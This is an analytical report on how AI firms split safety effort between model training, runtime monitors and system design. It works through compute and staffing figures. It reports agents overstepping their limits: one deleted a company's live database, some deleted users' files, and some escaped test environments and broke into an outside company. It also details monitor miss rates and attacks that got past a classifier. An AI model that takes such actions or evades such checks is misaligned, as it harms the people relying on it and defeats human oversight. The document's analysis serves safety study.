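# How AI safety effort is divided among training, runtime enforcement and system design in industry

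## Three places to spend safety effort, and the claim about their balance

AI safety work in industry tries to prevent harm caused by malicious users, by errors, or by models that act against their operators' wishes. A company can do this work in three places. It can train the model to behave better, check what the model does during use and stop what looks dangerous, or limit what the surrounding software lets the model do. Researchers, commentators and firms that sell safety products often claim that most teams put a lot of effort into training and little into the other two. No published study seems to measure the split directly. Anyone testing the claim has to first decide which work belongs in each category, then rely on partial evidence such as disclosures about computing power, staff counts, surveys and incident reports.

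Safety effort can go into three layers. Training-time safety changes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, to make the model behave better. Runtime enforcement covers checks on inputs, outputs or actions while the model is in use, but only checks that can block or stop something. System design covers limits that engineers build into the environment around the model, such as permissions, isolation, approval steps and a way to shut the model down. NVIDIA, which makes a secure runtime for AI agents called OpenShell, offers a useful test for this layer by placing the security boundary at the paths an agent must use to have real effects.

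Monitoring (reading a model's outputs or actions to detect problems) counts as enforcement only if it can trigger a block. Evaluation (testing a model or system, mostly before release) serves all three layers, so it needs its own count.

It also matters whether the effort is a developer's or a deployer's. A developer trains its own frontier models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. A deployer builds products or internal tools on a model, usually one that another company trained, so it can rarely change the model's weights.

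### A coding agent and a production database

In April 2026 a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files by itself, deleted the live customer database of the software company PocketOS. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). The volume held the live database and the backups.

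Training acts earliest. A developer wants a model that never proposes a destructive action, such as a deletion, or that stops and asks first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one attempt. OpenAI's coding models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user therefore made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward for leaving them alone. The score on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 for the previous model to 0.88, according to the card's figures as OwnYourAI reproduced them. Such training makes destructive actions less likely but cannot rule them out, and the improvement may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more readily than GPT-5.5. In July 2026, several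 developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly less likely to do such things. How likely a deployer's model is to do them therefore depends on the release.

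A runtime check would catch the delete command after the model issues it and before the computer runs it. Anthropic built such a check into its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted changes to a production database among the internal incidents that motivated it. The check fails when it misjudges what the user agreed to. For example, it sometimes lets the agent overwrite a project's history when the user only asked it to clean up a proposed code change. The check missed 17 percent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, but so few cases give only a rough estimate of the miss rate.

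A permission limit can block a command without judging whether it is safe. If the agent's credential works only in staging, a delete call outside staging returns an error. PocketOS had no such limit, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Its access tokens let the agent reach across environments, and Railway's interface let a single call wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more weight on these systems than on the model's decision.

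Even sound limits tend to weaken because people find them annoying. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the prompts. They caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so their result may understate how often people guarding a real database would catch such a command. Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the automated check still let 11 percent of the commands through.

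### How the mechanisms work

Safety fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned language from a large body of text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, describes two kinds of data for this training. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a good refusal for the model to imitate. Preference comparisons give two responses to the same request and label the harmless one. The developer can train a separate reward model to predict those labels and then adjust the main model to score well on it, or can fit the main model to the comparisons directly. Developers also mix in ordinary helpful conversations, since a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. The effect of safety fine-tuning seems shallow. Shah and colleagues cite research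 in which most of the change came from the first few tokens (word fragments) of the response, which may be why attackers keep finding phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training.

An output classifier is a second model that checks the response, often together with the request and the earlier conversation, and returns a probability that the content is harmful. If the probability is above a threshold set by the operator, the system withholds the response or substitutes a stock reply. A gentler option is to have a language model rewrite the response without the harmful part. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false refusals, meaning harmless requests or actions that a safeguard blocks. Every check adds delay and computation, so Shah and colleagues favour a hierarchy in which a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes only the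 suspicious cases to one that uses more. The operator can replace the classifier overnight without retraining the main model.

An action gate applies the same idea to commands. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and searches run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because a person can review them afterwards in version control. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier. Its quick first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons about the case. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. The two stages together blocked only 0.4 percent but missed more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action, and withholds the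 content of files and web pages so that instructions hidden there cannot influence its decision. After a block, the agent tries another approach. A human takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### DeepMind's two lines of defence

Shah and colleagues arrange such mechanisms into two lines of defence against misalignment, which they define as a model knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. The first is training, in which developers establish good oversight of the model's behaviour, use it to improve the model, and extend the training to situations where the model would otherwise go wrong. In the second, developers assume that training has failed. They treat the model like a company insider who may have bad intentions, and surround it with monitoring, access control and sandboxes (sealed-off environments in which a program can do little damage).

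The words "first" and "second" describe a sequence, not priorities. The paper doesn't give either line's share of budget or staff, and by its own account it puts significantly more emphasis on monitoring and security than Anthropic's earlier description of its approach did. The second line also combines runtime enforcement with system design, so even a DeepMind budget divided between the two lines would not show how much went to each of those.

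The PocketOS deletion falls outside the paper's scheme. The paper covers only harms big enough to hurt humanity significantly, and it sets honest mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should handle them. The remedies it mentions in passing include "shields" that verify an action before it happens, which are action gates.

### What belongs to which layer

Some kinds of work resist sorting, and a few are large enough to change a measured ratio.

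The computing power a company uses to train a classifier that guards a model counts as runtime enforcement, even though it is literally spent on training. The training changes the classifier's weights, not those of the model it guards, and the classifier's only purpose is to act at runtime. A company might well record this as R&D compute, the computing power used for research and training as opposed to serving customers. Comparing R&D with serving costs would then undercount enforcement.

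System prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, are even harder to classify. Shah and colleagues treat them as the simplest form of safety post-training, and OpenAI lists extra prompting in its coding tool under "Safety training". Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, instead group prompts with filters and guardrails as "inference-time alignment". They separate this from training and from the layer they prefer, "execution-time alignment", which consists of controls outside the agent's reach. But a prompt does not change a model's weights and cannot stop a command. The PocketOS agent had been given written instructions against destructive commands and, Chandler reported, did not follow them. Prompts are therefore best left out of all three layers. Leaving them out hardly affects a total in money or compute, but it could matter a good deal in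 a count of engineers' hours at a deployer.

The phrase "asks before acting" can be misleading in a similar way. Shah and colleagues list checking with the user before irreversible actions as a habit that a developer might train into a model, but a confirmation step in the database software produces the same dialogue on the screen. The habit belongs to training and the confirmation step to system design, because the agent can skip the habit but not the confirmation step.

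Red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, is evaluation and falls outside the three layers. How a developer uses the findings determines which layer the resulting work belongs to. A developer that uses successful attacks in fine-tuning is doing training-time safety. When the safety firm Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier, which was runtime enforcement.

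Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, also belongs to different layers depending on how it is used. Shah and colleagues call it an enabler that could help both training and monitoring, and basic interpretability research does not yet belong to any layer. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it added a related technique, classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to its defences against cyber abuse. These classifiers count as runtime enforcement.

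Information security may be the biggest of these items. Preventing theft of the weights protects every other safeguard, because someone with a stolen copy can fine-tune away the refusals and run the model without a classifier. But it does not stop a legitimately running agent from deleting a database. Weight security should therefore be counted separately, while the permissions and isolation that restrict an agent belong to system design, even where the same engineers build both with the same tools.

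A small change in software can turn monitoring into enforcement. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end the activity when it detects serious trouble. The monitor counts as enforcement because it can intervene, and it would not if it could only file reports.

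### The claim and the people who make it

The claim about balance bundles together assertions that could come out differently.

One claim is that developers put more effort into training-time safety than into runtime enforcement. This can be tested if effort is defined as compute, staff or money, though the answer may depend on which is used. It also depends on the kind of developer. *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford lecture (Stamos, 2026), explains that companies that keep their weights private combine trained refusals with filters, monitoring and rate limits on their own servers, whereas an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, carries only the safety training in its weights. The claim is therefore nearly true by definition for developers of open-weight models.

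Another is that deployers do the same. People usually mean that deployers rely on someone else's training, add a careful prompt and neglect the rest. The blog post *Agent Safety Lives in the Runtime* (2026) makes this criticism, arguing that much agent engineering still treats reliability as a matter of writing prompts. Taken literally, the claim is odd, because most deployers train nothing, and one with a single weak runtime check might still put more effort into it than into training. A ratio of effort would therefore reveal little, and it is more useful to count how many deployers have working checks and limits.

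The claim that the split is too lopsided is a judgement about adequacy, which spending shares alone can't settle. Restricting a credential to the staging environment may take an engineer an afternoon, while a large training run costs far more. A company that spends 95 percent of its safety money on training could therefore be well protected, and an even split doesn't guarantee that any layer is adequate. To judge the balance, one would have to know what harm remains and how much an extra dollar spent on each layer would reduce it.

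The fullest case comes from Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They searched the titles of 28,560 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2023 and 2025. Of the papers they tagged as alignment work, 58 to 64 percent concerned training and 5 to 8 percent concerned mechanisms that act at deployment, so there were roughly 8 to 12 times as many training papers. The deployment group includes sandboxes and permissions, so it covers both runtime enforcement and system design. They call the counts estimates because they relied on keywords and some of the web pages they used were cut short. They also observe that well-known deployment tools mostly appeared in documentation and technical reports instead of at these conferences, which would tilt the ratio towards training regardless of how companies spent their money. They write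 that training receives most of the funding for alignment research, but they give no funding data. They also note that safety in production relies on moderation services, permission systems and sandboxes, which fits poorly with the idea that industry neglects them.

Ng and colleagues also examined 52 incidents from 2016 to January 2026 and judged that working controls around the model would have fully prevented 40 and softened 11 more. They classified the incidents themselves, with hindsight, and they don't describe a similar estimate of how many failures a better-trained model would have avoided. The result supports the view that such controls are worth having, but it doesn't show how safety effort is divided. Some related work doesn't show this either. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume–Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that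 enforcing agent safety within any single layer of abstraction is insufficient in principle. In tests with *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of 128 workflows, the safety ranking of models could change substantially with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

Commentators tend to argue from principle. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* opens by asserting that most AI roadmaps bet on a future model safe enough to trust. It then applies a standard from a 1972 US Air Force study: the component that decides whether an action is allowed must be tamperproof, checked on every access, and small enough to verify completely. A large model meets none of these conditions. This is a decent argument for putting enforcement outside the model, but it holds however much companies already spend there, so it is not evidence of how they divide their budgets.

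Some proponents also have a product to sell or promote. Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, which ships a safety kernel of the kind their paper recommends. This doesn't make them wrong, and their account of current practice differs from the usual one. Ng and colleagues call training the dominant approach to safety, whereas Dobrin and Chmiel say that the dominant way to constrain agents is to use prompts, output filters and guardrail libraries inside the agent's own process. They object that an agent can reach and disable controls placed there. If they are right, companies already do a fair amount of runtime enforcement, and the shortage is in system design.

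## What laboratories disclose about compute

Figures for the share of computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI devote to safety range from 1 to 20 percent. Much of the spread arises because the figures are percentages of different totals. One total is a week of research at Anthropic, another is the chips OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and a third is the workloads covered by one monitoring system.

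Compute is still a sensible place to start because it is Anthropic's biggest expense and outsiders can count chips more easily than hours of careful thought. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic regards compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research and thinks its allocation shows where a developer is focusing.

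### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. The post measures how much AI research Anthropic's models perform, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic expects these numbers to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace.

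According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D in a sample week, 13 to 20 July. Safety's share of the compute for AI-driven R&D, meaning research that AI systems carry out themselves, was about 12 percent. R&D compute excludes serving customers, so neither figure is a share of Anthropic's total compute.

The two percentages shouldn't be added, because AI-driven R&D is presumably part of the R&D total. If so, the rest of the research had a safety share below 6 percent. For example, if AI-driven work used a quarter of R&D compute, its 12 percent safety share would contribute 3 of the 6 percentage points. The other three quarters would contribute the remaining 3 points, which is a safety share of 4 percent. AI-driven work also can't have used much more than half of R&D compute, because half at 12 percent would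 account for all 6 points. One possible reason for the difference is that the largest training runs, which mostly serve capability, use huge numbers of chips without an AI system doing the research.

Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it classed compute as capability when the work advanced safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express article *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. This rule probably undercounts training-time safety more than any other kind. For example, the reinforcement learning that taught OpenAI's coding model to leave a user's edits alone made the model both safer and more useful to programmers, so a similar run could easily count as capability under Anthropic's rule. Research on detecting deceptive models has less commercial value and would more easily count as safety. The 6 percent may therefore omit a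 good deal of safety work in training, the layer that supposedly gets the most effort.

Anthropic may also have overcounted safety work, because it classified the work itself and a company that wants to look careful has a reason to apply the safety label generously. The rule about ties limits the room for this but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to decide which work is a tie. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard methodology for such measurements.

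A single week is also a small sample. A large training run that week would lower the safety share even if every safety project ran as usual. The week also came before the changes Anthropic made in August, after its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, so the 6 percent doesn't include any compute those changes needed.

### Whether monitoring is in the 6 percent

Press accounts differ on how Anthropic used 6 to 12 percent of its computing resources. Mint, The Indian Express and Business Today call it safety work, while Bloomberg's account, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says the resources went toward "safety monitoring". If Bloomberg's wording were exact, all of it would be runtime enforcement or monitoring that can't block anything. If the other wording is right, most of it is probably research, which would include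 training-time safety and evaluation.

The second reading seems more likely. Business Today reports Anthropic's caveat that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. That caveat makes much more sense for research than for a monitor that runs on chips all day. Bloomberg also omits "R&D" from the denominator, which suggests some loose paraphrasing.

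Classifiers that check customers' conversations probably fall outside the 6 percent, because they run alongside customer traffic, which R&D compute excludes. The compute used to train them could still be included. The monitors on Anthropic's internal agents are harder to classify. Because the agents do R&D, their monitors might count as safety work within R&D, as ordinary research overhead, or as something outside R&D. The published descriptions don't specify which, and the amount of compute involved may not be small.

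### Monitors on Anthropic's own agents

According to the same post, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks all of their actions before execution, usually within seconds, according to Mint. The monitor can block an action, so it counts as runtime enforcement.

Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, and its monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That amounts to more than 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day.

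A second system reads transcripts of the agents' work after the fact. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans. Business Today reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that it reads 50 to 100 million a week. People see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. At that volume, software has to do nearly all of the reading, which uses compute.

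The internal monitor's block rate is hard to interpret. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, and the internal monitor blocks about 190 times less often. Some of the gap may come from what counts as a decision. Auto mode's classifier does not check file reads, whereas the internal monitor's billion decisions may include many trivial steps. Anthropic may also have set the internal monitor to stop only serious problems. In that case researchers would lose little time to false refusals, but more moderately bad actions would get through.

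A low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses dangerous actions. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists oversight metrics for how much activity Anthropic monitors, how long review takes and how often the system flags something. A miss rate would be more informative, and a company could estimate one by having testers plant dangerous actions among the ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor stops. Auto mode's misses are reason enough not to read "100 percent coverage" as complete protection.

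### OpenAI's pledge and its monitor

OpenAI's best-known figure comes from its July 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, over the following four years. In April 2026 the New Yorker, in a profile of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, put the amount delivered at 1 to 2 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* says the profile draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The figure therefore has substantial reporting behind it, but it doesn't come from an audit of OpenAI's clusters.

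Comparing the 20 percent pledged with 1 to 2 percent of a later total may overstate OpenAI's shortfall, because the pledge covered only compute the company had secured by mid-2023. That fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total as OpenAI adds chips. But for 1 to 2 percent of the later total to equal the amount pledged, OpenAI would need to have expanded its compute ten- to twentyfold. It seems unlikely to have grown that much by May 2024, when it dissolved the team that was meant to use the compute, less than a year after the promise. OpenAI therefore probably fell well short of its pledge, though not necessarily by a factor of ten or more.

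The other 20 percent figure is unrelated to the first. In August 2026, after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face, OpenAI described a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI won't bill customers for it, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). This report classes the figure as an overhead, measured against the workload that the safeguard covers.

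*Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes how the system works and where it applies. Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity token by token and flag anything suspicious. Specialised AI agents then analyse the flagged case and decide what to do, passing it to more powerful agents if necessary. OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergo reinforcement learning or evaluations in which they can use tools, and for every use of its then-unreleased model Astra. The 20 percent applies to the monitored inference, which is the computation a model does to produce output, and varies a lot with the workload.

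The 20 percent overhead is harder to interpret for reinforcement learning, because a training run alternates between inference, when the model attempts tasks, and updates to the model's weights. The monitor reads the attempts. If the overhead is 20 percent of the compute used for those attempts, monitoring adds less than 20 percent to the compute for the whole run.

People have already misread the 20 percent figure. Xataka's headline says AI companies now devote 20 percent of their resources to alignment problems, but the article explains that OpenAI is not claiming to spend 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment.

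A third OpenAI figure comes from Mark Chen, a senior research executive, who reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved to safety. Safety's total share can't be worked out from this shift alone, since a 5-point increase could take a company from 2 percent to 7 or from 10 percent to 15. The figure's meaning also depends on whether the base is all compute or only research compute, and whether the shift includes the new monitor.

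### Putting the percentages on one base

Such figures can be compared only as shares of the same total. Converting them requires knowing how a company divides its compute between research and customers, and how much of that compute the monitor covers. The splits below are invented, so the results only show how the conversion works.

If a company uses 70 percent of its compute for R&D and the rest for customers, and safety work takes 6 percent of the R&D compute, then safety work takes 4.2 percent of all compute (0.70 × 0.06). If R&D used only half of the total, the same 6 percent would come to 3 percent.

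Converting an overhead into a share of total compute requires an extra step because the overhead enlarges the total. Suppose the monitored workloads use half of all compute before monitoring. The monitor adds 20 percent of that half, or 0.10 of the original total. The new total is 1.10, so the monitor uses 0.10/1.10, or about 9 percent. In general, if the monitor covers a share *c* of the original compute, it uses 0.2*c*/(1 + 0.2*c*) of the new total.

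| Share of original compute that the monitor covers | Monitor's share of the new total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

A monitor with a 20 percent overhead would take at most a sixth of a company's compute, even if it covered every workload, because the monitor adds to the total. The share changes slightly if the company can't get more chips, since the monitored workloads then have to shrink to make room. In that case, with half of all compute monitored, the monitor takes 8.3 percent.

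The same formula applies to the shift that Chen reportedly described. A monitor with a 20 percent overhead would take 5 percent of the new total if it covered about 26 percent of the original compute, and 10 percent if it covered about 56 percent. So the monitor could account for the entire shift, with no extra chips for alignment research, or for very little of it if coverage is narrow.

The invented company might start with 100 units of compute, use 4.2 of them for safety work within R&D, and add 10 for a monitor that covers half of its workloads. Assuming the 4.2 units include no monitoring, safety would take 14.2 of 110 units, or about 13 percent. The company could truthfully announce that 6 percent of its R&D compute goes to safety, that 13 percent of all its compute does, or that safety monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by the workloads it covers. Because these percentages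 have different denominators, comparing them across companies would not show which company devotes more compute to safety.

In this rough example, the monitor uses more chips than all the safety work in the 6 percent once it covers more than 21 percent of the original compute. OpenAI hasn't given its coverage in any of these accounts, but it could be large. Astra became the company's flagship in September, and if the rule about monitoring every use still applied after the public launch, the monitor now reads a lot of customer traffic. This is weak evidence against the idea that developers leave little compute for runtime checks, at least at OpenAI since August 2026. It is weak because it applies Anthropic's safety share to a company that may have a different one, and because that share probably leaves out much of the safety work done in training.

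### Dean and Larsen's accounts

A standard way of accounting for compute would remove most of this guesswork. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They designed it mainly to let outsiders verify an AI slowdown, so it focuses on separating work that makes models more capable from everything else.

A company would first log every workload, recording its GPU-hours (the hours it occupies AI chips) and details such as who ran it, when, and on what kind of chip. It would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents, and sort the workloads into categories using both AI and human judgement. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects picked at random in proportion to their compute. A third-party auditor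 would then check the disclosure.

The published accounts would have a separate line for safeguard classifiers, which Dean and Larsen define as monitors that check for misuse. In their illustrative example, which doesn't describe any real company, the classifiers take 4 percent of all compute. Capabilities R&D takes 64 percent, non-capabilities R&D 4 percent and idle chips 7 percent. Serving customers takes 19 percent, plus 2 percent for customer traffic that the company later trains on.

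The example does show how much the safety share depends on the total used. Non-capabilities R&D is 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D, or 5.9 percent, almost the same as Anthropic's 6. Together with the classifiers, it makes up 8 percent of all compute. The classifiers alone would use as much compute as all the non-capabilities research, which an R&D share like Anthropic's would not show.

Dean and Larsen define safety work more narrowly than Anthropic does. They count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. Anthropic counted work as capabilities when it served both equally, so a project that mostly helped safety and slightly improved the model would presumably count as safety for Anthropic but not for Dean and Larsen. Anthropic's 6 percent figure would therefore probably be lower under their rule.

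The safety share of a developer's R&D compute could also rise without any more compute going to safety. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities R&D falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, and serving customers rises to 51 percent. (The 66 seems to combine the 64 percent with the 2 percent of customer traffic that feeds back into training.) If non-capabilities R&D stayed at 4 percent, its share of R&D compute would nearly triple, from about 6 percent to 4/24, or about 17 percent. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a policy document from the think tank Institute for Progress, explicitly treats moving compute and talent towards new applications, or towards safer AI research, as alternative ways to pace development.

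The classifier line wouldn't capture all of runtime enforcement. A monitor that watches for misbehaviour by the company's own agents fits the definition poorly, since the agents aren't customers misusing the product. Compute used to train a classifier would presumably appear under R&D. But the underlying log has a category for monitoring and would link each monitor to the workload it reads. An auditor could use that link to calculate the overhead directly and to see how much of the company's compute the monitor covers, which OpenAI's figure leaves out.

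Accuracy is a bigger problem. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong incentives to cheat. One of their main worries is that companies would label capabilities work as something else, which would inflate the safety lines. They think additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the possible error is larger than either of the 4 percent lines that matter here. An error that size would be tolerable for checking whether capabilities research had fallen from 66 percent to 20, but too large to distinguish a company that devotes 3 percent to safeguards from one that devotes 6.

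Dean and Larsen want the accounts disclosed through a channel where misreporting carries penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53 and moving later to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic disclosed its compute spending in October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure from January to June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025. This total covers both training and serving customers, and the report does not give the share spent on safety.

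Anthropic's S-1 filing doesn't seem to prominently disclose a separate safety budget. Mowshowitz (2026) went through the document closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and none of his ten takeaways is about a safety budget. The first is that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A figure in a note to the accounts could have gone unnoticed in a 335-page filing, but a prominent one would have been newsworthy in the weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown.

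As a rough conversion, if we use the invented 70 percent R&D share and assume the July week represents the whole half-year, 4.2 percent of $8.95 billion would be about $376 million. The true number could easily be half or twice that. The dollar figure includes infrastructure as well as chips, and one week in July is weak evidence about January.

Anthropic does warn in the prospectus's list of risks that using AI to speed up its own research may advance its models' capabilities faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. This is compatible with the July figures, even though they show a higher safety share in the AI-driven part of the research. A company can give 12 percent of a fast-growing activity to safety and still fall behind on safety if the other 88 percent moves quickly enough.

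Outside evaluators could in principle check such numbers, and Anthropic has promised to give several organisations access to internal data. In an early example of such access, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. It seems likely to redact a detailed breakdown of research compute for the same reason, so the public might hear from an evaluator that a safety share is accurate without seeing the supporting data.

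### What chips leave out

Compute is a much better measure of effort for some layers than for others. Xataka describes three parts to OpenAI's response to the July break-in: monitoring, alignment and containment. These correspond roughly to runtime enforcement, training and system design. Containment meant hardening the sandboxes, isolating more workloads and reducing privileges. The 20 percent covers only monitoring. A similar figure for containment would probably be close to zero however much work went into it, since removing a permission from an agent's account, for example, requires no chips.

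Anthropic's categories have the same problem. The table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after the fact from "blocking interventions", which contain model weight security, sandboxes, review of code changes and classifiers that block actions. Only the classifiers need much compute, so a compute total for the group would mostly measure them. A company that relied on strict sandboxes instead would appear to have done almost nothing.

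Pausing development for safety is another cost that doesn't appear as safety compute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned frontier run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its safety standards. In Dean and Larsen's accounts, the chips reserved for that work would count as idle or under their new use, although the delay may have cost OpenAI more than the monitor did.

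Good engineering can also make the safety share fall. If OpenAI improved the monitor's lightweight detectors enough to halve the overhead while catching just as much, the company's safety share would drop. A wasteful monitor raises the share and makes a company look more committed. A safety share measured in compute is therefore most useful alongside a measure of results, such as the miss rate.

The effort that compute figures miss is mostly people's time. Anthropic responded to its incidents in the summer partly with a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before they run. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* also reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work. The classifier uses some compute every time an agent acts, but the engineers barely show up in a count of chips, even though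 they do most of the work of rewriting permissions and rebuilding test environments.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, which compares what a company spends on things like chips with what it spends on people. If chips made up 90 percent of a company's safety spending, its compute accounts would describe most of its safety effort. For system design, the split is probably much closer to the reverse, so a count of staff would reveal more.

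## Counts and reassignments of safety staff

By one outside estimate, about 3.4 percent of employees at four leading AI developers worked full time on safety in early 2026. Olson (2026) published the estimate in March in a Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. It identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to investigate after the companies declined to give her their own figures.

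### How Glass.ai counted

Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work, according to a column in Mint. That work included aligning AI tools with human values, making them secure and keeping them from sending users into psychosis. The firm counted broadly, including safety fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounties (which pay outsiders to report flaws) and people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff".

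Including bug hunters inflates the safety share because they usually aren't employees. But someone whose profile says only "member of technical staff" is easy to miss unless another page connects them with safety. Olson calls the result a rough approximation that probably leaves out some relevant staff. The column doesn't include an error rate or Glass.ai's method for deciding whether people with generic titles worked on safety.

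Safety staff would be a small minority even if the count missed many of them. For their true share to be 10 percent, about 1,100 people would have to work on safety, and Glass.ai would have had to miss two out of three of them. That could have happened if safety work includes a lot of engineering by people with ordinary job titles, but it seems much less likely if the term means dedicated safety research.

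Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 to Anthropic. The column doesn't give Anthropic's total staff, but the company's stock-market filing allows a rough estimate. Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Steady growth would put it at 3,100 to 3,950 in mid-March, depending on whether it grew by a constant percentage or a constant number each month. The 119 would then be 3 to 4 percent of Anthropic's staff, about the average for the four companies. So the count is no evidence that Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-focused developer, devotes a larger share of its staff to safety than its rivals do, though a worse undercount at Anthropic than elsewhere could hide a real difference.

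### The companies' objection

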